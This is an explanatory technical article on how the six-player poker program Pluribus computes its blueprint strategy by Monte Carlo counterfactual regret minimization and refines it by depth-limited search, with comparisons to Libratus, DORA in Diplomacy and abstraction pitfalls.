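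*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) describes this problem in general terms. Self-play with vanishing regret approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. The players' choices may depend on one another because of their shared training history. A new opponent doesn't share that history, so play against one may not follow the pattern.

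CFR also eliminates iteratively strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other players do. Removing such actions can make others dominated in the smaller game, so the process is repeated. In three-player Kuhn poker, for example, calling a bet with the jack always loses one more chip than folding. Simple reasoning of this kind determines 21 of the 48 probabilities that make up a full set of strategies for that game.

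Ruling out dominated actions helps much less in hold'em. Folding an unbeatable hand to the last bet is dominated, but Ganzfried and colleagues point out that only a very small fraction of the actions in the full game are dominated. A player can avoid all of them and still play badly.

Pluribus's strategy is therefore not a proven equilibrium. According to *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026), the refinements Pluribus makes during a hand have no guarantee either. The paper proves a conditional guarantee for multiplayer search.

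Sonawane and Chheda make the opposite mistake of calling Pluribus exploitative and neural, because they assume that programs must give up equilibrium methods when equilibria are too hard to compute. Brown and Sandholm instead ran an equilibrium-finding algorithm in a game where it might not find an equilibrium, then tested the resulting strategy in play. Sonawane and Chheda's survey also states that game-theory-optimal play guarantees at least breaking even, which is true only with two players who alternate seats.

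### Why self-play might work in poker anyway

Facebook AI notes that poker players have little opportunity to communicate and collude, and warns that the approach may not succeed in every game with several players. The lack of opportunity to collude helps explain why a player like Ann is usually safe. Bob has no reason to move her chips to Carol unless he and Carol have an arrangement. He might do it by accident, since bluffing more costs him nothing, but then his habits are as likely to help Ann as to hurt her, unless something biases them one way.

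Another possible explanation is that hold'em hands soon become two-player contests. Most players fold in the first betting round, and once only two remain, whatever one player wins, the other does not. Two-player theory then applies to the rest of the hand, given the pot and the hands each player could hold. It doesn't apply to the first round, where up to six players decide whether to continue, and their decisions determine which hands the last two players could hold.

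This gap matters in three-player Kuhn poker. In the equilibria that Szafron and colleagues found, at most one player calls a bet, so every hand with a bet ends with no more than two players. Even so, the second player can shift winnings from the first player to the third. Getting down to two players quickly may limit such losses, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

MacQueen and Wright offer a more precise explanation, based on constant-sum polymatrix games. In these games, each player plays a separate two-player game against each rival, uses the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the results. The total of all players' payoffs is constant. Under these conditions, the average strategies from self-play do approach an equilibrium.

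Even in such a game, an equilibrium strategy may not protect the player who uses it. In an example called Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack player 0 or each other, and player 0 chooses whether to relax or defend. Attacking player 0 wins a chip if player 0 is relaxing. Players 1 and 2 can also each win a chip by attacking the other while the other is attacking player 0. If they attack each other, neither wins anything.

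In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes while the other two players attack each other. Neither attacker gains by switching alone to attack player 0, because the one who switches would win one chip and lose one to the other attacker. But if both switch to attack player 0, player 0 loses two chips.

To rule this out, the players' strategies must also be close to equilibrium in each two-player contest taken separately. Offense-Defense fails this test, since player 1 would gain by attacking player 0 if those two were alone. MacQueen and Wright prove that, when a game with $n$ players comes close to meeting both conditions, a strategy from self-play can do worse against new opponents than it did in training by at most

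$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

The number $\delta$ measures how far the payoffs are from a sum of two-player contests, and $\gamma$ is the most that any player could gain by changing strategy in one of those contests. The new opponents may use any strategies for which these values of $\delta$ and $\gamma$ hold.

Poker can't be divided exactly into two-player contests, because what a player wins by calling can depend on what several others do. But it may come closer when everyone plays sensibly. MacQueen and Wright give an example called Bad Card, in which two players hold good cards and a third holds a bad one. The full game can't be divided into two-player contests, but it can be divided exactly if players never make the mistake of folding a good card.

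They tested the idea on a three-player, eight-card version of Leduc hold'em, using strategies from many separate runs of CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. On average, $\delta$ was 0.009 and $\gamma$ was 0.004, which gives a limit of about 0.026 on the loss against strategies from other runs. The limits they calculated were on average two and a half times the largest losses they found. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where self-play strategies often fail with new partners, $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were both much higher.

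In the same experiments, MacQueen and Wright found that a player could gain no more than 0.017 by deviating from the strategies CFR produced in this game, and no more than 0.013 with CFR+. Earlier researchers had found a gain of 0.130 and concluded that CFR didn't reach an equilibrium there. In three-player Kuhn poker, earlier work cited by Ganzfried had already reduced the possible gain to 0.0045.

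This is the only one of the three explanations supported by measurements, but they come from Leduc poker, played with eight cards. Six-player hold'em is too large for the same test, and MacQueen and Wright only conjecture that good players stay within a part of that game that nearly splits into two-player contests. Their Leduc result also covers only opponents who learned by self-play, not humans or anyone searching for weaknesses.

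### Diplomacy, where self-play did badly

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They give orders to their units at the same time, and in the "no-press" version they can't talk. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order exactly matches the attack. Allies must therefore settle on the same plan, and many different plans would work if both followed them. Choosing a plan is much like choosing where to stand in the Lemonade Stand game.

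*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data. The size of the game was evidently not an obstacle, since DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, scoring 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

The results were very different with seven players, where an equal share of the score is 14.3%. One copy of DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, while one SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA also failed to cooperate with a version of itself from a separate training run. One copy from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first. In Leduc hold'em, by contrast, strategies from different runs lost very little when they played each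 other.

DORA then played in a tournament that Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Each game had one program and six humans. DORA averaged 13% over 50 games, with a standard error of 3 points, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Its average was close to an equal share but far below that of the best players.

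A program called Diplodocus-High averaged 27% in the same tournament and ranked first. It also trained by self-play, but was penalized for straying too far from human play, which it had learned from game records. Pluribus beat professionals without any human data. This fits Bakhtin and colleagues' view that six-player poker is "highly adversarial," so a player rarely needs to guess what joint plan another player has in mind.

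## Computing the strategy by self-play

Before Pluribus played anyone, Brown and Sandholm computed a strategy, which they call the blueprint, for the entire six-player game. Copies of the program played one another for eight days, starting from random play. In matches, Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first betting round and used it in later rounds as the basis for a finer search.

The self-play algorithm keeps a running total for every action in every situation. Facebook (2019) estimates that storing these totals for full no-limit hold'em would take more bytes than there are atoms in the universe. The game must therefore first be made smaller through abstraction, which limits the bet sizes and treats similar hands as the same.

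### Fewer bet sizes

A player with 10,000 chips may be able to raise by thousands of different amounts, but a bet of 200 chips is hardly different from a bet of 201. The blueprint therefore allows only one to 14 raise sizes at each decision, each a fraction of the pot, along with folding and calling whenever the rules permit them. Brown and Sandholm picked the sizes by hand, keeping those that earlier versions of the program had used with significant probability.

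The choice of bet sizes is widest in the first betting round, where Pluribus usually doesn't search. In the third and fourth rounds, the first raise has at most three possible sizes: half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's remaining chips. Later raises can only be the pot or all-in. Each extra size multiplies the number of possible betting sequences. For example, going from three options to four at each of four consecutive decisions increases the number of sequences from 81 to 256.

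The shrunken game still has 664,845,654 betting sequences, of which 413,507,309 came up in training. After the first round, the program reserved memory for a sequence only when it first came up. Brown and Sandholm say this more than halved memory use, although only 38% of the sequences never came up.

Limiting the bet sizes has two disadvantages. The player may miss a better size, like the bettor in the river example who gives up about 8 chips a hand by betting 100 instead of 200. Opponents can also bet amounts the blueprint doesn't cover. If it covers only bets of 100 and 200 chips, it has no reply to a bet of 150. In the first betting round, Pluribus treats a bet close to a size in the blueprint as if it were that size. Otherwise, it generally searches for a reply.

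Earlier programs rounded every unfamiliar bet, which could make them track the pot size incorrectly. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a 5-chip bet into a pot of 4, which a program would probably treat as a bet of 4. If the program calls, the pot holds 14 chips, but its strategy continues as if there were 12. Further unfamiliar bets can increase the error.

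### Grouping similar hands

A player's two private cards can form 1,326 combinations, but before any community cards appear, the particular suits don't matter. The two and six of spades are worth as much as the two and six of hearts. Merging such equivalent hands leaves 169, and the blueprint treats each one separately in the first round. In each later round, it sorts every combination of private and community cards into one of 200 groups.

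| Betting round | Strategically different card situations | Groups in the blueprint | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 169 | 169 | 1 |
| Second | 1,286,792 | 200 | 6,434 |
| Third | 55,190,538 | 200 | about 276,000 |
| Fourth | 2,428,287,420 | 200 | about 12.1 million |

After the same betting, the blueprint plays every hand in a group identically. For example, a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight may share a group. This usually does little harm, but Brown and Sandholm warn that grouping can remove subtle differences that matter at the highest level of play, so Pluribus never groups different hands in the current betting round when it searches during a match.

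The groups come from k-means clustering, a standard method that describes each hand by a list of numbers and puts hands with similar numbers together. *Evaluating State-Space Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Burch and colleagues, 2013), which Brown and Sandholm cite, studied which numbers to use. A hand's average chance of beating a random hand at the end is one option, but hands with similar averages sometimes need to be played differently. Before the community cards, the average is 57.0% for a pair of fours and 57.5% for the jack and ten of spades. The fours usually finish with a chance near that average, while the jack and ten finish either strong or weak depending on the community cards.

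Johanson and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of possible outcomes. They measure how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one hand's spread into another's. By this measure, a pair of fours is 3.1 units from a pair of sixes and 6.2 from the jack and ten. Once all the community cards are out, no spread remains, so they compare hands by their chances against each of eight classes of opposing hands.

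The blueprint groups hands in each round without regard to their groups in earlier rounds. If it also had to separate hands by their 169 starting groups, 200 groups in the last round would allow barely one for each. Johanson and colleagues compared the two approaches in two-player limit hold'em, using simplified versions of the game of nearly equal size. Every program that ignored earlier groups beat every program that kept track of them. However, CFR has not been proven to converge when programs discard earlier groups in the way they do for poker, even with two players.

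### One iteration of self-play

The original form of CFR goes through the entire game on every iteration. Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR, which samples part of the game each time. Each iteration updates the strategy of one player, called the traverser, and the six players take turns in this role.

1. The program deals a random hand. Whenever someone other than the traverser has to act, it picks one action at random, using that player's current probabilities.
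2. Whenever the traverser has to act, the program tries every available action and plays each one out to the end of the hand. It does the same at any later decision the traverser reaches.
3. At each of these decisions, the program works out the average value of the actions, weighted by the traverser's current probabilities.
4. It adds the difference between each action's value and this average to the action's running total, called its regret.
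5. It sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets, a rule known as regret matching.

Because the program controls all six players, it can compute how each would have responded to a different choice and what would have happened as a result, whereas a human player reviewing a hand can only guess.

Let $I$ be a situation in the shrunken game, which consists of a group of hands and the betting so far. Let $\sigma(I,a)$ be the probability of action $a$ there, $v(a)$ the action's value on this iteration and $R(I,a)$ its regret. Steps 3 and 4 are

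$$v = \sum_a \sigma(I,a)\,v(a), \qquad R(I,a) \leftarrow R(I,a) + v(a) - v$$

and step 5 is

$$\sigma(I,a) = \frac{\max(R(I,a),\,0)}{\sum_b \max(R(I,b),\,0)}$$

If no action has positive regret, all actions get equal probability. Since every regret starts at zero, the first iteration is completely random.

Suppose that folding, calling and raising have regrets of −50, 100 and 300. The positive regrets add up to 400, so the traverser folds with probability 0, calls with probability 1/4 and raises with probability 3/4. Now suppose the traverser has already put 100 chips in the pot, and on this iteration folding is worth −100 chips, calling 60 and raising −20. The average value is

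$$0 \times (-100) + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 60 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times (-20) = 0$$

The new regrets are −150, 160 and 280. The positive ones add up to 440, so the probability of calling rises from 25% to about 36%, and that of raising falls from 75% to about 64%. Calling did better than raising in this hand, but that may have been luck, so one hand moves the strategy only partway toward calling. As the regret totals grow, each new hand changes the strategy less.

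### Why sampling works

In the original algorithm, the value of an action to player $i$ is

$$v_i(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h) \sum_z \pi(h \cdot a, z)\,u_i(z)$$

Here $h$ is one of the exact deals and betting histories that the player can't tell apart, and $z$ is a way the hand could end. The player's winnings at $z$ are $u_i(z)$, and $\pi(h \cdot a, z)$ is the probability of reaching $z$ after taking action $a$ at $h$. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the other players' actions would lead to $h$ if player $i$ did everything possible to reach it. The method is called counterfactual because of this assumption, which lets the player learn about situations that their current strategy avoids.

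Monte Carlo CFR doesn't calculate these weights. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) gives the general rule, which is to divide a sampled regret by the probability of sampling that situation. Pluribus draws the cards and the other players' actions with their actual probabilities, so the probability of sampling each history equals its weight. Dividing by that probability cancels the weight, so the simple update in step 4 is right on average.

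Sampling makes the result noisier, but the total regret still has a limit. Suppose a player acts in $N$ situations with $k$ actions each, and $D$ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoffs. By the bound in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, there is a chance of at least $1-\rho$ that the player's total regret after $T$ iterations is no more than

$$N D \sqrt{kT}\,\left(1+\sqrt{2/\rho}\right)$$

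At 95% confidence, the bracket is about 7.3 with sampling and 1 without it, but an iteration that follows one deal takes far less computation than a pass through the entire game. In both cases, the bound on average regret falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many iterations.

Kuhn poker shows how this process can produce bluffing. Suppose the first player has passed and the second holds the jack. If everyone plays at random, a bluff wins 1 chip half the time and loses 2 half the time, for an average loss of half a chip. Passing always loses 1 chip, so the second player learns to bluff. The first player learns to call with the queen, since many of the bets are bluffs. Bluffing then loses more than passing, so the second player bluffs less. The current strategies can keep swinging back and forth, but their average approaches the equilibrium, in which the second player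 bluffs with the jack one time in three.

### Reducing the influence of early play

A regret is a running total, so the random play of the first iterations affects the strategy long afterwards. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, illustrate this with a choice between three actions that pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Choosing at random loses 333,333 on average, so after one iteration the first action has a regret of 333,333 and the second 333,334. The second action is the best, but the algorithm keeps choosing the first almost as often because the third action's large loss has given both nearly the same regret. Ordinary CFR needs 471,407 iterations to settle on the second action alone.

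Linear CFR reduces the influence of early iterations by giving iteration $t$ a weight of $t$. After $T$ iterations, the first one makes up $2/(T^2+T)$ of the total weight instead of $1/T$, which is about 0.02% instead of 1% when $T = 100$. In the example with three actions, it settles on the best one after 970 iterations. The worst-case bound on regret rises by only about 15%.

Pluribus applied the weighting in steps. Every ten minutes for the first 400 minutes, the program multiplied all its regrets and stored strategy totals by

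$$\frac{T/10}{T/10+1}$$

where $T$ is the number of minutes since the start. The factor is 1/2 after ten minutes, 2/3 after twenty and 40/41 after 400. Multiplied together, these factors reduce the regrets from the first ten minutes to 1/41 of their original size. Brown and Sandholm stopped there because the multiplications took time and no longer helped enough to justify it. The 400 minutes were only about 3.5% of the eight days.

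Experiments with parts of two-player no-limit hold'em suggest that linear weighting made self-play about three times faster. It helped most when the pot was small compared with the players' stacks, because a player can then make very expensive mistakes. CFR+, the variant behind Cepheus, resets negative regrets to zero. It is much faster than ordinary CFR when both go through the whole game, but it loses that advantage when combined with sampling.

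### Skipping bad actions

After the first 200 minutes, the program skipped the traverser's worst actions, those with a regret below −300,000,000, in 95% of iterations. In the other 5% it explored every action, so an action that had become useful could recover. The program also kept regrets from falling below −310,000,000, which made it possible for bad actions to recover and prevented the stored numbers from overflowing.

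Skipping, or pruning, makes each iteration quicker. It also makes the strategy depend more on hands that a good player might actually hold, which Brown and Sandholm consider the more important benefit. A group in the second betting round covers 6,434 card situations on average, which all share one strategy. Many of them involve private cards that a good player would already have folded, and with pruning the program visits those situations only about a twentieth as often. This helps more with six players than with two, because good players fold most hands early in a six-player game.

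The program never skipped actions in the last betting round, where no later groups could benefit, or actions that end the hand immediately, which take little computation to evaluate. It also decided once per iteration whether to skip, whereas Libratus decided separately for each action and so needed more random numbers. Brown and Sandholm think these changes to their earlier pruning method roughly doubled the speed.

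Pruning may also help explain the choice of linear CFR. Pruning relies on very negative regrets to identify bad actions, and CFR+ erases them. In Brown and Sandholm's 2018 experiments, another discounted variant did better than linear CFR over long runs, but it also stops negative regrets from growing without limit.

### Building the final strategy

CFR's two-player guarantee covers the average strategy from self-play but not the final one, which may still be swinging as strategies do in Kuhn poker. With six players, Brown and Sandholm had no theoretical reason to prefer the average, but they still used a form of averaging that needed fewer computing resources.

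The program began storing the average strategy for the first betting round after 800 minutes. Once every 10,000 iterations, it played through the round and counted the actions it chose using the current strategy. For the later rounds, it saved a copy of the current strategy to disk every 200 minutes, making a little over 50 copies in eight days, and the blueprint averages these copies. Keeping a running average for every round would have nearly doubled the memory needed and slowed each iteration.

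### What the computation cost

Computing the blueprint took eight days on a 64-core server, or 12,400 core hours, and used less than 512 GB of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at 2019 cloud computing rates. The server was one node of the Bridges supercomputer in Pittsburgh, and the program used no graphics processors.

The memory figure follows roughly from the abstraction. If each of the 413.5 million betting sequences needs one regret for each of 200 groups, and each regret takes 4 bytes, the total is about 331 GB. Storing all 665 million sequences with 8 bytes per regret would have taken more than 1,000 GB. Brown and Sandholm could have used a larger machine for training, but the compressed blueprint also had to fit on a machine with 128 GB of memory during matches.

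Libratus used around 15 million core hours to develop its strategies, according to Carnegie Mellon University, about 1,200 times as many as Pluribus. Much of the saving comes from searching only part of the way ahead during play, which makes a coarse blueprint sufficient. The $144 cost estimate leaves out the earlier versions of Pluribus, whose play Brown and Sandholm used when choosing the raise sizes.

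### No human hands

The program computed the blueprint without any records of play by humans or other programs, so the blueprint can't be fitted to the habits of professionals, amateurs or any particular person. Professionals therefore can't undermine the strategy by changing their habits. But the strategy also isn't adjusted for mistakes that nearly every human makes, even if a simple adjustment would profit from them.

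People influenced the result indirectly, since Brown and Sandholm chose the raise sizes and the features used to group the hands came from human knowledge of poker. Within those limits, self-play reached some of the same conclusions as human players. Early in training, the program often limped, meaning that it called the big blind instead of raising or folding. It gradually stopped doing this in every seat except the small blind, as most good players advise. But it also learned to start a betting round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call. This is known as a donk bet, and players generally consider it a mistake. Pluribus does it far more often than professionals do.

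Pluribus learned its strategy by playing only against copies of itself, which were limited to the same few bet sizes and the same groups of hands. This can cause subtle errors, because the program can learn to exploit limits that real opponents don't have.

### How the computation can go wrong

Waugh and colleagues show this error in a game where a player chooses between two actions. The safe action wins at least 5 against any reply. The risky one wins 8 against one reply and nothing against another. Suppose the shrunken game leaves out the reply that defeats the risky action. If it offers the player only the safe action, they choose it and win at least 5 in the full game. Adding the risky action makes the shrunken game more detailed but produces a worse strategy, because the player switches to that action for the 8 and a real opponent can then choose the omitted reply, leaving the player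 with nothing.

They found the same effect in Leduc hold'em, where they could measure exploitability exactly. In the limit version, they let players see only whether the community card matched their own. When both players could also tell all three ranks of private card apart, the first player's equilibrium strategy in the simplified game had an exploitability of 360 thousandths of a bet per hand in the full game. When both treated the jack and queen as the same card, the exploitability was lower, at 272 thousandths.

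The table gives their results for the no-limit version when both players had the same bet sizes.

| Allowed bets | Exploitability, in thousandths of a bet per hand |
|---|---|
| All-in | 238 |
| Pot, all-in | 373 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 185 |
| Half pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 94 |

Adding a bet equal to the pot made the strategy worse, but adding further sizes made it better. Waugh and colleagues proved that extra detail can't hurt when the opponent in training can play the full game, but hold'em is too large to train that way. Brown and Sandholm expected a finer blueprint to play better. Programs that solved larger games usually won the annual computer competitions, which supports their view, but the Leduc results show that extra detail doesn't guarantee a better strategy.

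Johanson and colleagues measured how much of a strategy's exploitability comes from training against a limited opponent. Their best program for two-player limit hold'em had an exploitability of 282 mbb/game after ordinary self-play. When they trained a strategy with the same groups of hands against an opponent not limited to those groups, its exploitability was 65 mbb/game. The grouping therefore allowed a much safer strategy than self-play had found. However, the safer strategies tended to lose slightly in direct matches against those from ordinary self-play, so a designer who wants to win matches may choose a different blueprint from one who wants to minimize the worst case.

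Someone building such a program needs to tell the common faults apart, because they have different remedies.

When groups are too coarse, the program plays different kinds of hands the same way. For example, it may call as often with a small pair as with two cards that could become a straight. A common cause is sorting hands by average strength. Longer training doesn't fix this, so if results stop improving while the program still misplays recognizable types of hand, it needs more groups or better features for sorting hands.

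**Too few iterations** leave some random play in the strategy. In situations that the program has rarely visited, regrets are near zero or dominated by a few lucky hands, so it may choose an obviously bad action, or its choice may change from one saved copy to the next. A sequence it has never met has no regrets, so regret matching picks every action equally often. About 251 million of the blueprint's sequences are in this state. Good players avoid most of them, but a human can enter one deliberately, which is one reason a program benefits from searching during play. Averaging hides some of the instability, but it can also preserve bad actions from earlier strategies at low probabilities.

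**Unsuitable bet sizes** show up when opponents do unusually well with particular amounts. Libratus's nightly repairs were meant to fill such gaps. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* describes the same weakness in Slumbot, which can be exploited because its set of actions is limited. It is harder to notice when the program itself lacks a size it should be using. Brown and Sandholm's method keeps the sizes that earlier versions used, so it can remove useless sizes but can't find a good one that no version was offered.

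In a small two-player game, exploitability measures all these faults with a single number. For six-player hold'em, builders have to rely mainly on matches between versions, which can be misleading. Johanson and colleagues warn that one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Two of their programs had almost the same exploitability, about 282 and 283 mbb/game, but one beat the other by 25 mbb/game.

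### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

Recent solvers still use CFR, but many compute more of the strategy during play and less in advance. The program behind *GTO Wizard Benchmark* computes a strategy for the actual stacks and bet sizes as needed, with no precomputed blueprint. It combines an equilibrium-finding algorithm with neural networks trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play.

*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a two-player solver that also looks only part of the way ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. By default it merges only strategically identical hands, so it avoids the faults of coarse grouping, but it still limits the bet sizes. On a desktop, one iteration over more than a billion possible histories takes about 50 milliseconds, which allows around 100 iterations in five seconds.

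Other work speeds up the algorithm itself. The structure of a game stays the same between iterations and only the numbers change, so *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) lays out the calculation once and then repeats it on a graphics processor. It runs 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier method for such hardware, but it handles only two-player games small enough to go through in full. *Correlated Chance Sampling for Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) keeps the kind of sampling Pluribus used and changes only how the program draws the cards.

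## Refining the strategy during a hand

The blueprint is coarse after the first betting round, so during a match Pluribus computes a more detailed strategy for the part of the game still to be played, which researchers call a subgame. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes this computation, called search, as the most intricate part of the program.

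### When Pluribus searches

Pluribus usually follows the blueprint in the first betting round, where the blueprint is most detailed. It searches only if an opponent's raise is more than 100 chips away from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain in the hand. For example, if the blueprint covers raises of 300 and 600 chips, Pluribus rounds a raise of 380 to a nearby size, partly at random, and follows the blueprint. A raise of 450 is 150 chips from both sizes, so Pluribus searches for a reply if four or fewer players remain.

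From the second round on, Pluribus always searches. How far ahead it looks depends on the round and the number of players.

| Round | Players at the start of the round | Where the search stops |
|---|---|---|
| First | Any number, if four or fewer remain | Start of the second round |
| Second | Three or more | Start of the third round, or just after the second raise if that comes sooner |
| Second | Two | End of the hand |
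| Third or fourth | Any number | End of the hand |

A depth-limited search stops before the end of the hand. Libratus always searched to the end, which was practical because it had one opponent and seldom searched before the third round. Each extra player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue. Brown and Sandholm estimate that limiting the depth cut the required computing power and memory by a factor of at least 100,000, and they call it the most important improvement behind six-player play. Facebook AI says the earlier methods could not have handled six players even with 10,000 times as much computing power.

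A single search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two processors. When Pluribus plays copies of itself, it takes about 20 seconds per hand, roughly half the time professionals take.

### Estimating what each player holds

A chess program searches from a fully visible position, but in poker the opponents' cards are hidden. Pluribus therefore starts its search from the public betting and community cards, plus a range for each player, which gives the probability of each hand the player could hold. Two cards from a deck of 52 make 1,326 possible hands, and at the deal each has a probability of 1/1,326. The first three community cards rule out every hand that contains one of them, leaving 1,176.

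Pluribus also tracks its own range as an outside observer would see it. Its opponents can't see its cards, so their best decisions depend on every hand it could be holding.

When a betting round ends, Pluribus updates the ranges with Bayes' rule and makes the start of the new round the starting point, or root, of the next search. If $P(h)$ is the probability that a player holds hand $h$, and $\sigma(a \mid h)$ is how often that hand would take action $a$, then after the player takes that action

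$$P(h \mid a) = \frac{P(h)\,\sigma(a \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,\sigma(a \mid h')}$$

Pluribus has no access to an opponent's real $\sigma$, so it uses its own, which amounts to assuming that each opponent plays as Pluribus would have played in their seat. It takes this $\sigma$ from the blueprint if it hasn't searched yet in the hand, and from the latest search if it has.

Suppose an opponent is equally likely to hold hand A or hand B, and Pluribus's strategy would raise with A 90% of the time and with B 30% of the time. If the opponent raises, the probability of A becomes

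$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.45}{0.60} = 75\%$$

and that of B becomes 25%. A second raise with the same frequencies would make them 90% and 10%.

If the real opponent never raises with B, the first raise already means A for certain, and the 25% is wrong. The mistake can be expensive. Suppose the raise is the last bet of the hand, Pluribus holds cards that beat B but lose to A, and it has to pay 25 chips to call for a pot that already holds 125. Calling appears to be worth

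$$0.25 \times 125 - 0.75 \times 25 = 12.5$$

chips on average, but against this opponent it loses 25 every time. The error can also go the other way. Against someone who raises with B as often as with A, Pluribus would underestimate B and might fold when it should call.

### One strategy for every possible hand

Given the ranges, Pluribus solves the subgame by self-play, using the same family of algorithms that produced the blueprint. For subgames that are large or early in the hand, it uses the sampling method described for the blueprint. For smaller, later subgames, it uses a version that evaluates all possible private hands together and samples only the community cards.

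Pluribus distinguishes between cards much more finely in its model of the subgame than in the blueprint. It treats every hand in the current round separately. For later rounds, it sorts hands into 500 groups per round. Brown and Sandholm computed these groups separately for each set of first three community cards, whereas the blueprint's 200 groups cover all such sets. The subgame model still limits betting, with one to six raise sizes at each decision and between 100 and 2,000 betting sequences in all.

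The solution gives the probability of each action for every hand Pluribus could hold at that point. Pluribus looks up the hand it actually holds only after finding this solution, then chooses an action at random using the probabilities for that hand.

If Pluribus solved only for the hand it actually held, its play would reveal too much about that hand. Brown and Sandholm point out that opponents would always fold to a player who bet only with the best possible hand. The equilibrium bettor in the river example also bluffs with some worthless hands, so opponents can't tell whether a bet is a bluff. Poker players call this mixing of strong hands and bluffs "balance".

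### Why fixed values fail

Chess programs look some moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position is if both sides play well from there. In a game with hidden information, these estimates aren't enough to choose a strategy, even when they are exact.

Brown and Sandholm show this with a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses a throw and keeps it hidden until the second player has chosen. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second will play the equilibrium strategy, an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors. Every throw is then worth zero, so the search could settle on always throwing rock. That does no harm against the equal mix, but the second player can switch to always throwing paper and win every time.

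*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss counts double if either player throws scissors. The equilibrium strategy is to throw rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. As in the ordinary game, all three throws are worth zero in equilibrium. A one-move search therefore gets the same values in both games, but the games need different strategies, so no calculation from those values alone could be right for both.

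The values fail because they are correct only if the opponent's later play is fixed, but the opponent's best later play depends on the searcher's strategy. One remedy is to let the opponent choose how to continue. The table shows the first player's result in ordinary rock-paper-scissors for several ways the second player might continue.

| First player's throw | Equal mix | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors |
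|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The second player has to pick a column without knowing the row. Always throwing rock now loses a point to "always paper", and only the equal mix guarantees zero. A search that includes these columns will find that mix.

DeepStack instead dealt with the same problem by training a neural network to estimate values from the players' ranges. The estimates depend on how the searcher has played, because that determines its range. But training took more than a million core hours, and the computation required grows with the number of players and the amount of hidden information.

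### Four ways of playing on

Pluribus lets each player still in the hand choose among four continuation strategies at the points where a depth-limited search stops. One is the blueprint. The other three each take one action (folding, calling or raising), multiply the blueprint's probability of it by five at every decision, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30% in some situation. Multiplying the folding probability by five raises it from 0.2 to 1.0, so the three values add up to 1.8. Dividing each by 1.8 gives new probabilities of about 0.56 for folding, 0.28 for calling and 0.17 for raising.

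| Continuation strategy | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Biased towards folding | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Biased towards calling | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Biased towards raising | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

An action that the blueprint never takes has zero probability in all four strategies, which keeps the biased ones reasonable. If the blueprint were an exact equilibrium in a two-player game, each biased version would be a best response to it, because the bias would only change how often the player chooses among equally good actions.

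The players choose at the same time and may randomize among the four continuations. Each player must make the same choice in all situations that look the same to them, so the choice can't depend on an opponent's hidden cards. The self-play algorithm treats the choice as one more action in the subgame.

A player can choose among the four options separately for each hand and betting sequence, so even 100 such situations allow $4^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that in two-player zero-sum games, the method provably leads to an equilibrium if it has enough continuation strategies.

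Brown and colleagues tested how many values the search needs at each stopping point, using a two-player game that ends after the second betting round. The program had to answer a bet of three quarters of the pot, which its blueprint didn't cover. With one fixed value at each stopping point, searching was worse than rounding the bet to a size in the blueprint. More values improved it greatly, and with 16 the strategy was almost as hard to exploit as one that had included the bet from the start.

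They also built Modicum, a program that plays full two-player hold'em on an ordinary four-core processor. The table gives its results against two earlier champions, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Modicum's method | Against Baby Tartanian8, mbb/game | Against Slumbot, mbb/game |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per stopping point | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
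| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Against Baby Tartanian8, most of the improvement came from searching, but the extra values turned a loss into a win. Against Slumbot, the last two results are too close to tell apart with confidence. Neither opponent searched during play or looked for Modicum's weaknesses, so these matches couldn't show the full benefit of guarding against an opponent that changes strategy.

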